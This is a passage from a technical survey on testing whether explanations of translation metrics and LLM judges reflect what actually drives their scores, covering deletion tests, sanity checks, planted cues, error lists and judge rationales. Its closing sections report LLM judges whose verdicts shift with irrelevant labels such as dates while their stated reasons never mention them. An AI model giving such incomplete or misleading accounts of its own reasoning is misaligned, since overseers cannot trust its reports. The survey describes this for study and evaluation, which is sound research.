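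Translation metrics can have the same problem. If a metric's scores all lie within a narrow range, every deletion has a small effect. Comprehensiveness then looks poor and sufficiency, as DeYoung and colleagues define it, looks excellent, whichever words the explanation highlights. Both measures are therefore informative only when compared with the results for random words.

### Unnatural inputs

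Deleting or masking words can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates this with a model that learns to rate single words as positive or negative. To explain a rating, a developer replaces the word with a mask token and measures how much the output changes. But the model was not trained on the mask token for this task, so each attribution is measured against an output that depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the model's random starting weights.

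Hase and colleagues accept that the replacement causes the change in output. But they argue that part of this change reflects things the model never learned, whereas people expect an attribution to show what the model learned from its data.

To fix this, they also trained the model on a copy of each training example with most of its words removed at random. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and the models became much more robust to deletions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires similar training in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of a stated set of changes within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on changes of that kind.

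This is good advice for someone building a metric, but not for someone who wants to understand a published version of COMET. Retraining would produce a different metric, and the explanation would describe that one.

Deletion tests nevertheless remain the usual way to evaluate attributions. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its method won all 40 comparisons in one set of deletion tests, which replaced sentences of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens. These results show that the method finds sentences whose replacement by this token affects the model's output, which isn't quite the same as finding the sentences the model relies on when it reads normal text. Comparisons can also be unfair if the test removes more information under one method's attributions than under another's. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions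 with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes correcting for the expected loss of information.

### Deleting an error creates another error

Text with a missing word is less likely to be unusual input for a translation metric, because real translations often omit words. But an omission is also a mistake that a good metric should penalise, which creates a problem that sentiment classifiers don't have.

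Take the mistranslation "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert" again. An explanation states that the score is low because "bekamen" is the wrong verb. Here are invented scores from two metrics, with the verb deleted and with the verb corrected to "wurden":

| | Original | Verb deleted | Verb corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric A | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Metric B | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

Deleting "bekamen" lowers the score by 0.25 under both metrics, so an attribution method that works by deletion will credit the word with raising the score. In a sense it does, because a sentence with the wrong verb is better than one with no verb.

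Correcting the wrong verb raises B's score by 0.15 but A's by only 0.01, so A barely penalises the error. The explanation is therefore right about B and wrong about A, even though "bekamen" is important to both scores when importance is measured by deletion.

Whether deletion is a fair test depends on the kind of error. If a translation wrongly reads "the bridge is not open", deleting "not" corrects it, so deletion is a fair test for added words. Deleting a mistranslated word replaces a mistranslation with an omission. If the error is itself an omission, there is nothing to delete, and the tester has to insert what is missing. Sufficiency tests don't help with any kind of error, because a word such as "bekamen" isn't a translation of anything on its own.

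Correction needs its own controls. Metric A's rise of 0.01 might be meaningful if harmless changes, such as replacing "Dinge" with "Sachen", never move its score by more than 0.001. If the metric uses a reference, the correction may also raise the score only because the new word appears in the reference. Trying a correct alternative that isn't in the reference would show whether this is the case.

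Testers can also start with a good translation and add errors. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) did this for Indian languages by deleting, replacing or misspelling names and other entities. It also included paraphrases as harmless changes, which had little effect on COMET's scores. *AskQE* (2025) sorts its added errors into minor and critical, so a tester can check whether critical errors lower a metric's score more than minor ones.

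The edits themselves may be faulty. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (2025) had GPT-4o insert errors into correct translations, then checked ten edits of each type by hand. More than 70% were as intended, which still allows for many failed edits. When an edit fails to introduce an error, a metric may well be right to give both versions the same score.

### Acting on the explanation

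If a fault named in an explanation lowered the score, fixing it should raise the score. To test this, a researcher can give translators the explanation without the score, have them fix only the faults it names, and run the metric on the revised translation.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) applies this idea to decisions made by rules, where a program can work out exactly what each repair would achieve. Twenty language models explained why requests had been refused by seven rule systems for computer access and US benefits. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which rules out admission. Gemma-4-12B cited only the assets, so the family could bring them under the limit, apply again, and be refused because of the home.

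That explanation is true and reflects a rule that applied, so it would pass most tests of faithfulness. Arunkumar asks whether any change to the facts an explanation cites would reverse the decision if the request stayed the same. When several reasons applied, knowing whether an explanation correctly named a reason was almost no help in predicting whether it passed Arunkumar's test (the AUC was 0.49, where 0.5 is chance). For 37% of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, the person would still have been refused after changing the cited facts.

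Explanations that cite the right facts may still give poor instructions. Arunkumar asked three of the models to tell people exactly what they would need to change, then ran the rules with those changes. Of the explanations, 81 to 86% proposed a usable change, but only 17 to 21% succeeded.

The study also asked other language models to judge the explanations. Ratings from the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, predicted success with an AUC of only 0.62 when the question was whether the reasons were correct, but 0.97 when it was whether following the explanation would work. The first question resembles a check in *Remedy-R* (2025), a translation metric that writes out its reasoning. In that check, a language model rates an explanation's "faithfulness" by whether the source and the translation support its claims. This can catch invented errors, but it doesn't test what drives the score.

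Arunkumar's models explained decisions made by rules, so the percentages don't carry over to translation metrics. Metrics also usually give partial credit, so fixing one of several errors should change the score, but there are exceptions. WMT's 2026 formula starts at 100 and subtracts 10 for each major error, so a translation with 12 major errors scores zero. Fixing one or two of them leaves the score at zero, and fixing a third raises it to 10. A tester who tried each repair separately would conclude that none of the errors mattered, so repairs need testing together as well.

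The score can also rise even if the named error did not affect it. Competent translators may make the whole sentence more fluent while fixing that error, and a metric that responds only to fluency would then give a higher score. To check for this, researchers can have the same translators make equally large improvements that the explanation does not mention, and compare the changes in score.

### Scrambling the metric

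If an explanation describes how a metric works, it should change when the metric stops working. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on image classifiers. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer and working back to the first, and recomputed the attribution map at each stage.

Plain gradients passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which traces the output back to the pixels and keeps only positive signals, failed because its maps looked much the same even after every layer had been randomized. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which involves no classifier, produces similar images.

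With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of scrambling, but the ranking of the pixels from most negative to most positive almost immediately lost its correlation with the original ranking. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so features of the input remain visible in the map whatever the model does. A person comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed the change in ranking.

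In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new classifiers, which could only memorise the labels. If a map is the same for such a classifier as for the original, it can't be showing what the original learned about how images relate to labels.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that these results depend on the task. When each image contained several objects and the label depended on only one, guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random model. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on how the tester draws the random weights.

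For a metric like COMET, the natural first step is to scramble only the network that turns sentence embeddings into a score. Embedding alignment fails this test because it doesn't use that network. To adapt the label-shuffling test, one can shuffle the human ratings among the translations and retrain the metric. The test sentences should be long, with several words that a map could plausibly highlight, since two maps of a four-word sentence may look alike by chance.

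If a map fails the first step, that is strong evidence that it doesn't explain the score, provided that the scrambled metric responds to different words than the original does. Passing proves little, because even a program that generated random attributions from the metric's weights would produce a new map whenever the weights changed, and so would pass.

### Planting a false cue

None of the tests so far starts from a known right answer. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created one by teaching a model to rely on a cue of their own:

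1. They chose a rule based on made-up tokens. In the simplest version, one token means that the text is positive and another that it is negative. In a harder version both tokens appear, and their order determines the label.
2. They copied some of the training texts, inserted the tokens at random positions, and set the labels according to the rule. This made the training data 20% larger.
3. They trained one model on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
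4. They checked that the first model had learned the rule. It labelled at least 99.7% of new texts with planted tokens correctly, while the second model got 50%, which is chance.
5. They computed attributions for the first model and counted how often the planted tokens came out on top.

The test is convincing because the check in step 4 shows that the planted tokens decided the label. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for short movie reviews. BERT is the same general type of language model as the one inside COMET, and LSTM is an older design.

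| Attribution method | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word token as neutral input | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, padding as neutral input | 0.79 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
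| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Small technical choices changed the results substantially. The first two rows use the same gradients, which contain many numbers per token. Taking the overall length of each token's gradient found nearly every planted token in BERT, while averaging its numbers found fewer than half. Changing the neutral input of integrated gradients from the mask token to padding lowered its result for ordered pairs from 0.71 to 0.14. No method was best for both models, so a good result on one model is weak evidence about another.

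Rei and colleagues applied the length of the gradient, or gradient norm, to COMET, where it agreed least with the errors that people had marked. In BERT, it was the best method for finding what the model used. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the contrast is another reason not to choose a method by its agreement with people.

A version for translation metrics would be straightforward but expensive. A developer could copy some of the rated translations, insert one of two made-up words into each copy, and set the rating to 90 for the first word and 20 for the second, regardless of the translation's quality. After training on these copies, the metric's score should change a lot when one word is swapped for the other, while the score of a metric trained without them should change little. If both hold, an attribution method that fails to highlight the word has missed something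 that certainly drives the score.

Success would be less conclusive, because Bastings and colleagues tested only English classifiers with two labels and trained each model once. Their cues were also conspicuous tokens. A real metric may instead favour long sentences or a formal style, which highlighted words cannot show well.

*Explanation Bias is a Product* examines the opposite case, in which no word or position in the training data is associated with a label. If an attribution method still favours certain words or the start of the text, that bias comes from the method itself. Testing an attribution method on a metric trained with shuffled ratings could expose such biases in the same way.

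### Limits on what any attribution can guarantee

Mathematical results show why a method's formal properties can't replace these tests. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on a baseline. It is linear if, when the model only adds up separate contributions from its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would have had alone.

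Suppose a user wants to know whether the score rises or falls when one input number increases slightly. The user looks at the attribution and guesses. Call the guaranteed rate of correct guesses a for models where the score rises and b for models where it falls. Someone who always guesses "rises" has a = 1 and b = 0, and someone who tosses a coin has 0.5 for both, so guessing without looking at the model gives a + b = 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for flexible models, no rule based only on a complete and linear attribution can do better:

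a + b ≤ 1

The proof works because, for any attribution and any behaviour near the input, some network produces that attribution and behaves that way. In the experiments with trained networks, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but not on images.

Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many runs it takes to test changed inputs directly. If a tenth of the possible changes to an input would reveal that the score depends on it, 22 random tries have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. The number of runs grows quickly when several inputs are changed together. In their example with ten inputs, detecting a small effect nine times out of ten takes about 20,000 runs. Testing a specific claim about one wrong verb takes far fewer runs because the change to make is already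 known.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, and the program Lean checked the proof. When features rise and fall together, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete, where complete now means that it orders every pair of features. Fluency and accuracy are probably such a pair, since bad translations often lack both. Two training runs might produce equally good metrics, one relying more on fluency and the other more on accuracy. A ranking that stays the same across both runs is then wrong about one of them. This limits claims about what a type of metric relies on, but it doesn't rule out finding what one particular trained metric does.

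### A sequence for a translation metric

The tests refute different claims, so the tester should first write down what the explanation implies. The explanation about "bekamen" makes one claim about the verb and another about the use of the source. If the explanation comes with a highlighted map, the map adds claims of its own. The following order runs roughly from the cheapest test to the most expensive:

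| Claim | Test | Result that refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong verb cost points | Correct the verb, and separately make several harmless changes | The correction raises the score no more than the harmless changes do |
| The metric compares the translation with the source | Keep a correct translation and change "complicated" to "simple" in the source | The score does not fall |
| The score depends more on the highlighted words than on others | Delete the highlighted words, then equal numbers of random words | Both deletions change the score equally |
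| The map reflects how the metric turns embeddings into a score | Scramble the final layers and check that the scores now respond to different words | The map stays the same |
| Following such explanations raises the score | Have translators make only the named repairs, singly and together, and compare with other repairs of similar size | The named repairs raise scores no more than the others do |
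| The attribution method finds what drives metrics of this design | Plant a cue and confirm that the metric uses it | The cue is not among the top attributions |

The first four tests can begin with a single sentence, but a claim about the metric's general behaviour needs many sentences. The last two tests need a collection of translations from the start, and the final one also requires training a new metric.

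Refuting one claim doesn't necessarily refute the others. An alignment map may stay the same when COMET's final layers are scrambled and still highlight a verb that lowered the score. Correcting the verb would then confirm the explanation for that verb, though the map would still be unreliable for other sentences. With metric A, the explanation fails at the first step if replacing "Dinge" with "Sachen" also changes the score by 0.01. No later result in the table could then support the claim that the wrong verb lowered that score.

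## Lists of errors, and whether the score comes from them

Two metrics that both show a score and a list of errors can produce them differently. In one, a language model lists the errors and the metric computes the score by applying a fixed penalty to each, so deleting an error from the list changes the score by a known amount. In the other, a model outputs the score and the list separately, and no rule keeps them consistent, so deleting an error might not change the score.

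### Scores computed from the list

The usual way to build the first kind is to give an LLM instructions and worked examples in the style of MQM. The LLM lists each error with its location, category and severity, and a short program adds up the penalties. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *MQM-APE*, use this formula:

score = max(−25, −25 × critical − 5 × major − minor)

Suppose the LLM lists one major error and three minor ones. The score is −5 − 3 = −8. Without the major error it would be −3, and without one of the minor errors it would be −7. If the LLM had graded the major error as critical, the score would be −25, and the three minor errors would not lower it further because −25 is the minimum.

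As with WMT's 2026 formula, the list shows the errors from which the score is calculated. But an error that the LLM overlooks does not affect the score, however serious it is. For example, if a translation leaves out a sentence and the LLM does not list the omission, the score is the same as if the sentence were there.

Which errors an LLM lists can depend partly on the prompt. *Rubric-as-Experts* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) varied the rubric, the set of error types described to the model. With a compact rubric, Qwen3-8B found 65.6% of the words that people had marked as errors in Chinese-to-English translations, and 14.8% of the words it marked matched theirs. With a comprehensive rubric, it found 76.5%, but only 10.9% of the words it marked matched.

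In one example from Xu and colleagues, a translation turns the Chinese for "China and the West" into "the Midwest". Without a detailed rubric, the model found a ninth of the words that people had marked as errors. With successively longer rubrics, it found two ninths, seven ninths and finally all of them, although by then more than two thirds of its marks were on words that people had left unmarked. Xu and colleagues evaluated only the lists and computed no scores. But if each listed error carries a fixed penalty, extra entries lower the score, so the rubric can contribute to a low score without appearing in the list.

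Their full system also has a gate that skips any translation it predicts to be correct. On the Chinese-to-English test, it skipped 386 translations, 36 of which contained marked errors, so an empty list from this system may mean only that the search for errors never ran.

A score can come entirely from a list of errors and still be nearly worthless. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied fixed penalties to the error lists of several reasoning models, which are LLMs that write out intermediate steps before answering. For the two smallest models, accuracy on individual translations was the same to the decimal whether the models received the source, the reference or both. The accuracy measure treats small differences in score as ties, using whatever threshold gives the highest accuracy. The identical figures suggest that calling every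 pair a tie worked best, in which case the scores added nothing.

### Correcting each listed error

Lu and colleagues try to remove unimportant errors from the list before computing the score. For each error, the same LLM corrects the translation and then compares the corrected version with the original. It makes the comparison twice, to reduce bias towards the version that comes first. The error stays on the list only if the LLM rates the corrected version as better.

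The test used eight LLMs on 106,758 translated segments. Selectively discarding errors raised agreement with human rankings of individual translations for all eight, by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. Most of the discarded errors were minor. Discarding errors at random lowered agreement, so the improvement does not come merely from shorter lists.

The remaining lists still matched human marks poorly. For Llama3-8b, the share of its marked words that people had also marked rose from 9.0% to 10.4%, and the best model reached only 21.4%. The filter also cannot add errors that the LLM missed.

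This procedure resembles the repair test for explanations, but it tests the importance of an error, not the basis of the metric's score. If the LLM changes "bekamen" to "wurden" and then ranks the result higher, the wrong verb affects how it compares translations. That does not establish why the LLM listed the verb as an error. To find out, Lu and colleagues would have had to run the error-listing step again on the corrected translation and check whether the penalty disappeared. They also replaced the LLM's comparison with CometKiwi's scores and got similar results. But CometKiwi is a separate metric, so a higher CometKiwi score for a corrected translation does not show how the LLM compiled its list.

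The filter does add one known step to the explanation, since each remaining entry counts partly because its correction won the comparison. But a false error can still pass the filter. Suppose the LLM wrongly lists "Dinge" and, while rewriting it, also repairs "bekamen". The new version is better, so "Dinge" stays on the list. Lu and colleagues suspect a related problem in one of their models, Tower-13b, which sometimes corrects several major errors at once. The comparison can also be wrong. For the smaller Tower-7b, CometKiwi and another trained metric, BLEURT, both rated the corrected version lower in 30% of the cases that the LLM had approved.

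### How xCOMET combines a score and a list

Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, built a metric that produces scores and error labels side by side. Both come from the same language model, but separate output layers compute them. When a reference is available, the calculation has five steps:

1. The model reads the translation three times: with the source, with the reference, and with both. Each reading gives a direct score and, for every token of the translation, the probabilities that it is correct or part of a minor, major or critical error.
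2. xCOMET averages the probabilities over the three readings and gives each token a label.
3. It joins neighbouring error tokens into a span, which takes the most severe of their labels.
4. It adds up penalties of 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one. The list score is 25 minus this total, divided by 25, and cannot fall below zero.
5. The final score is a weighted average of the four scores:

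final = 1/9 × source + 1/3 × reference + 1/3 × both + 2/9 × list

In the same example of one major error and three minor ones, the list score is (25 − 8) / 25 = 0.68. If the direct scores are 0.90, 0.93 and 0.96, the final score is 0.88, which is 0.12 below a perfect score. The list accounts for 0.07 of that gap. The other 0.05 comes from the direct scores, and no entry in the list explains it.

The two parts can disagree much more than this. If all three direct scores are 0.5 and the list is empty, the final score is 0.61, and the user sees a mediocre score with no errors listed. If the direct scores are all 0.9 and the list contains five major errors, the final score is 0.70, although the list alone would give a score of zero.

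In the extreme case of an empty translation, there are no words to label, so the error list is empty and contributes its full 22 points on a 100-point scale. *Remedy-R* reports a stress test in which xCOMET gave empty translations an average score of 74. The direct scores must therefore have averaged about 66 out of 100, so they also failed to penalise the missing text properly.

A score computed from a list of errors depends on the penalties as well as the list. Under Lu and colleagues' formula, a translation with one critical error (−25) is worse than one with three major errors (−15). With xCOMET's penalties, the first translation is better, with a score from the list of 0.60 compared with 0.40 for the second. It is hard to tell which penalties a metric uses from its agreement with people. When Zhan and colleagues changed the penalties for their two largest models, average agreement moved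 by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

### Agreement between xCOMET's list and its score

Guerreiro and colleagues measured how closely the list score and the direct score agree. For the larger of their two models, the correlation between them was 0.78 when the model read the source, 0.77 with the reference and 0.82 with both. The list score's correlation with the final score was 0.92, but the final score includes the list score, which accounts for some of that agreement.

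These correlations are high, but they do not show that the direct scores depend on the listed errors. Guerreiro and colleagues note that no explicit mechanism aligns the two outputs, and suggest that the shared language model aligns them during training. The agreement could also come from the training data, because the human scores in much of it were computed from the errors that people had marked. Two separate networks, one trained on the scores and the other on the marked errors, would therefore also tend to agree.

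Even a correlation of 0.82 leaves about a third of the variation in the direct score unexplained by the list score. Some of that variation is useful, since the final score had a correlation of 0.609 with human ratings, compared with 0.525 for the list score alone. The direct scores may reflect problems that the list misses, or they may only measure severity more finely than three fixed penalties can.

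Better evidence of a connection comes from a test in which Guerreiro and colleagues planted errors in translations where xCOMET had listed none. Reversing a negation or changing a number or name typically lowered the final score by around 20 points out of 100. One critical error on the list can directly lower the score by only 8.9 points (2/9 × 10/25 of the full score). Unless xCOMET listed several errors, more than half of the drop must have come from the direct scores, so both parts of the score responded to the planted error.

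However, the list sometimes missed the damage. When a language model had replaced some of the words in Chinese-to-English translations, the larger xCOMET model listed no errors in 17% of cases. If the score also fell in those cases, the list could not explain the drop. Guerreiro and colleagues report missed errors and score drops separately, so their results do not show how often both occurred in the same translation.

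### Writing the errors down first

A generative model can write its list of errors or analysis before the score. That text is then part of the model's input when it generates the score, so the errors may well affect the score. But no formula calculates the score from the errors, even though the order makes it look as if the score follows from them.

Zhan and colleagues compared this arrangement with fixed penalties. When the reasoning model QwQ scored its own listed errors, its average agreement with people was 68.1, slightly below the 68.3 from fixed penalties. They then had a different model, Qwen-2.5 32B, score the errors listed by the reasoning models. The results were close to those of Qwen-2.5 alone, and they could not tell whether the lists or the scorer accounted for them.

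This comes closer to testing the link than most work on error lists, but two sets of scores can agree with people's judgments to a similar degree and still differ on individual translations. A more direct test would add or remove one serious error in the list given to the scorer while keeping the translation the same. If the score did not change, it would not depend on that entry.

Remedy-R generates an analysis of accuracy, fluency and completeness, then a score from 0 to 100. In one example, the analysis lists several problems with a German translation, and the score is 65. The listed problems don't determine that score, since the same analysis could have been followed by a 45.

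The model is trained on about 60,000 pairs of translations with human ratings but no marked errors. For each pair, it writes an analysis and two scores. The reward is zero if the scores put the translations in the wrong order. Otherwise, the reward increases as the scores get closer to the human ratings. Two outputs with the same scores earn the same reward, even if one analysis is accurate and the other lists errors that don't exist. Training favours analyses that tend to lead to good scores, so the model may learn to base its scores on the analysis, but the reward does not require this.

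Two further results concern only the analysis. In the "faithfulness" check mentioned earlier, GPT-4o-mini's average rating ranged from 76.9 for the smallest version of Remedy-R to 79.5 for the largest. Translation models also revised their own translations better when given the analysis. Qwen2.5-14B's average xCOMET score rose by 2.2 points when it revised unaided and by 3.4 when it used Remedy-R's analysis. The analysis evidently contains useful advice, but it would be just as useful if it had no effect on Remedy-R's score.

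### Rewarding the list as well as the score

Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, also reward the model for naming the correct types of error. They trained small models to name the error types in English-to-Malayalam translations, describe them, and then give a score. In their best setup, closeness to the human score makes up 60% of the reward, correct error types 25% and correct formatting 15%. No part of the reward depends on whether the score is consistent with the error types.

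Suppose people gave a translation 20 out of 100 because half of it is missing. If a model outputs "No errors" followed by a score of 20, its output is contradictory, yet it receives 0.75 out of 1, losing only the part for error types.

The best model's scores had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.571 when it was trained with the error-type reward and 0.550 without it. Sindhujan and colleagues take this as evidence that learning about errors improves scoring. The evidence is weak, because the other two models they trained did better without the error-type reward. The best model also did worse with it when all parts of the reward had equal weight (0.542 against 0.550).

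The prompts in this experiment also included short remarks from human annotators about what was wrong with each translation. These remarks had a much larger effect, raising the rank correlation of the same model, Gemma-3-4B, from 0.226 to 0.411 before any training. The scores therefore depend on descriptions of errors, at least when people supply them. Sindhujan and colleagues did not test whether the scores also depend on the errors that the model itself names. They compared the named error types with reference labels, which gave an F1 of 0.643, and the model's scores with human scores.

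### Better lists do not always give better rankings

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM evaluators on how they list errors and rank translations. It uses 300 English passages, each with two Russian translations that professional linguists annotated for errors. The table shows results for GPT-5.2 with different instructions. F1 combines the share of expert-marked errors that the model found with the share of its marks that were right. The ranking column shows how often the better translation scored higher when scores were calculated from the listed errors using fixed penalties.

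| Instructions | F1 for listed errors | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted from MQM | 31.4 | 63.0% |
| Adapted from ESA | 35.5 | 59.3% |
| Popov and colleagues' own scheme, short | 34.2 | 59.7% |
| Own scheme, full definitions | 31.2 | 58.3% |
| Own scheme, full definitions and examples | 39.3 | 56.7% |

The instructions that produced the best error lists also produced the worst rankings. Some of the difference could be chance, since there were only 300 pairs, but an evaluator can also list errors well and still rank translations badly. Suppose one translation has one major error and the other has four minor ones. With penalties of 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one, the second translation is better by a point. An evaluator that finds all five errors but grades the major one as minor has a perfect F1 and ranks the pair wrongly. If it finds only the major error and grades it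 correctly, it ranks the pair correctly despite a much lower F1.

Showing both translations in one prompt can have a similar effect. With Gemini 3 Flash, correct rankings rose from 68.0% to 73.3%, while the share of expert-marked errors the model found fell from 38.9% to 32.5%. The errors the model lists for one translation therefore depend partly on the other translation in the prompt. A user who sees only the list would not know this.

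In Popov and colleagues' own scheme, fixed penalties link the overall score to the list, but the model also gives accuracy and fluency scores directly. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked 65.7% of pairs correctly with the penalty-based score, 68.3% with its accuracy score and 70.7% with its fluency score. These figures measure agreement with the experts' judgments, not whether the accuracy score would rise if someone corrected a mistranslation on the list.

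## Written reasons given by language-model judges

An LLM judge usually gives a rationale, which is a reason for its verdict written in ordinary sentences. It might prefer the second of two answers "because it is clearer and more complete". A reader can check whether the second answer is clearer and more complete, but not whether those qualities decided the verdict. A rationale doesn't list penalties that a reader could add up, and it often doesn't identify particular words that a tester could delete or correct.

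In many tests, researchers therefore add something to the prompt that should not affect the verdict, check whether it does, and then check whether the rationale mentions it.

### Swapping labels between two answers

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached short labels to pairs of answers. With dates, their test runs as follows:

1. Give the judge a question and two answers, followed by a statement that the first answer dates from 2025 and the second from 1950.
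2. Ask for the better answer and a brief reason.
3. Swap the two labels, leave everything else as it was, and ask again.
4. Record whether the verdict changed and whether the reasons mention the dates.

The labels are unrelated to where the answers actually came from. The answers stay in the same order in both runs, so any bias toward the first answer affects both runs equally.

The researchers tested six judges on 100 pairs from each of two collections. ELI5 contains plain-language answers to factual questions on Reddit, and LitBench contains short pieces of creative writing. Some of the results for dates:

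| Judge | Texts | Shift towards the "2025" label | Reasons that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ELI5 | 30% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | ELI5 | 37% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ELI5 | 37% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | ELI5 | 32% | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | LitBench | 29% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | LitBench | 9% | 1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | LitBench | 71% | 0% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku favoured the supposedly newer text but never mentioned its date in their reasons. Qwen3 mentioned dates in more than half of its reasons on ELI5, but its verdicts shifted about as much as GPT-4o's. On the stories, Qwen3 almost never mentioned dates, yet its verdicts shifted by nearly the same amount as on ELI5.

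Marioriyad and colleagues define the shift in two ways. In their text, it is the share of verdicts that change after the swap. In their tables, it is the difference between how often the judge picks the first answer under each labelling. *The Silent Judge*, an earlier paper by Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), gives the rates behind GPT-4o's 30% shift. GPT-4o picked the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer had the newer date, and in 42 when it had the older one.

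More than 30 verdicts could have changed. Suppose GPT-4o chose the answer with the newer date in 40 pairs, the answer with the older date in 10, the first answer both times in 32, and the second answer both times in 18. It would then have picked the first answer 72 and 42 times, as reported, but 50 verdicts would have changed. The published rates allow for anywhere from 30 to 86 changes.

The difference is the better measure of a consistent preference, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. For the same reason, it cannot show that a label had no effect. With labels for the author's gender, the shifts were between −6% and 4%. These labels may have had no effect, or they may have changed many verdicts in both directions.

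Claude 3 Haiku's 71% means that it gave opposite verdicts on at least 71 of the 100 story pairs. For each of those pairs, it gave a reason for preferring one story and then a reason for preferring the other. Both reasons may have been true, since one story could have better dialogue and the other a better ending. But the stories were the same in both runs, so their qualities alone cannot explain why the verdict changed.

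Other labels had similar effects. GPT-4o shifted by 18% towards an answer labelled as an expert's over one labelled as from an unknown source, and it never mentioned the label. When one author was labelled as educated and the other as uneducated, Qwen3 shifted by 74% on the stories and mentioned education in 13% of its reasons. Averaged over all judges and labels, the shift was about 23% on LitBench, where 2% of reasons mentioned the label, and about 18% on ELI5, where 10% did.

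A judge can also mention a label that makes no consistent difference to its verdicts. Qwen3 referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on ELI5, but the verdict shift was only −3%. Someone checking the rationales for bias would have suspected ethnicity in Qwen3 and missed the effect of dates in GPT-4o.

The prompt asks for the number of the better answer before the reason. A language model generates text one token at a time, so these judges had already given their verdicts when they began to write their reasons. A reason may still describe what led to the verdict, but the written text cannot have contributed to it.

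### Fixing the evidence before the scores

Reversing that order might help. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested a three-step procedure. The judge first writes notes on each text's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note. It is not allowed to give a verdict yet or change the notes later. Next it scores each text from 0 to 5 on every criterion, using only the notes. The total scores then determine the verdict.

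They compared this procedure with ordinary judging on five small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries in a pair, giving the same content in different words. But the judge saw labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to an older program that extracts sentences. The two summaries were usually about equally good. Two people each compared 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties.

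In the main test of stability, the judges gave a verdict after seeing false labels, then judged again after seeing the correct ones. Ordinary judges changed 76 to 85% of their verdicts. When the evidence was fixed first, the same models changed 5 to 22%.

Much of this improvement may come from ties. Without labels, the judges that wrote notes first called 82 to 94% of the pairs ties, while the ordinary judges never called a tie. A tie was the right answer for these pairs, so writing notes first made the judges more accurate. But when a judge rarely picks a winner, labels can reverse few of its choices. Tapwal and colleagues do not compare the procedures on pairs in which one summary is clearly better and "tie" would be wrong.

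The ties were not completely stable either. Gemma-2-9B called 923 of 1,000 pairs ties when it was shown false labels and wrote notes first, but it changed 22% of its verdicts after seeing the correct labels. If both figures refer to the same pairs, at least 143 ties became preferences.

The experiment also lacks a condition in which the judge answers again with the labels unchanged. Some models may revise a verdict just because they are asked a second time, and the 76 to 85% would include those revisions. Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge the lack of confidence intervals and repeated runs.

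Their counts also cast doubt on whether the judges followed the labels at all. Without labels, Mistral-7B preferred one member of the pair in 550 cases and the other in 450. With correct labels, it preferred the former all 1,000 times. With the labels swapped, it still chose that same member all 1,000 times. Adding labels clearly changed the verdicts, but a judge that followed them would have reversed its preference when they were swapped.

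The labels could also influence which passages the judge quotes in its notes, because the printed prompt shows them beside the summaries while the judge writes. The prompt tells the judge to score from the notes alone, but nothing enforces this. A stricter version would hide the labels until the notes were complete and then send only the notes to a separate scorer.

### Rewritten reasons

Tapwal and colleagues also compared the explanations that a judge gave with and without labels when its verdict stayed the same. They measured the distance between the embeddings of the two explanations as

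distance = (1 − cosine) / 2

and report averages of about 0.75 to 0.81, which they interpret as substantial rewriting. By this formula, a distance of 0.75 means a cosine of 1 − 2 × 0.75 = −0.50, and 0.81 means −0.62. Two English explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries would hardly ever have such negative cosines.

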